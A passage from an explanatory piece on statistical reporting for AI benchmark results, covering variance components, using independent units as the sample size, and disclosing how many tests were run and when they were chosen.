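With the variance components, readers can recalculate the test for their own claim. Someone who cares only about these 200 items needs just the run component. The standard error is then √(0.20/1,000), or 1.41 points, and the same gap has a p-value of 0.005. Without the components and the claim, a reader can't tell whether 0.005, 0.12 or neither is the relevant figure. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the item and run variances and the ICC next to the score. If the benchmark has clusters, the report needs the cluster variance as well.

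The sample size should be the number of independent units. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) ran each of 175 programming tasks three times per condition, averaged the paired differences within each task and reported a sample size of 175, not 525. In the invented benchmark, the sample size is 40, and a report that gives only "n = 1,000" leaves out the main reason the result is not significant.

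Analysts should also report how many tests they ran and when they chose them. Bodner fixed the items, tests and decision rules for each round of experiments before sending any requests, and corrected for multiple tests within each round. Bodner also reports that a single correction across the first four rounds would have removed two of the positive results.
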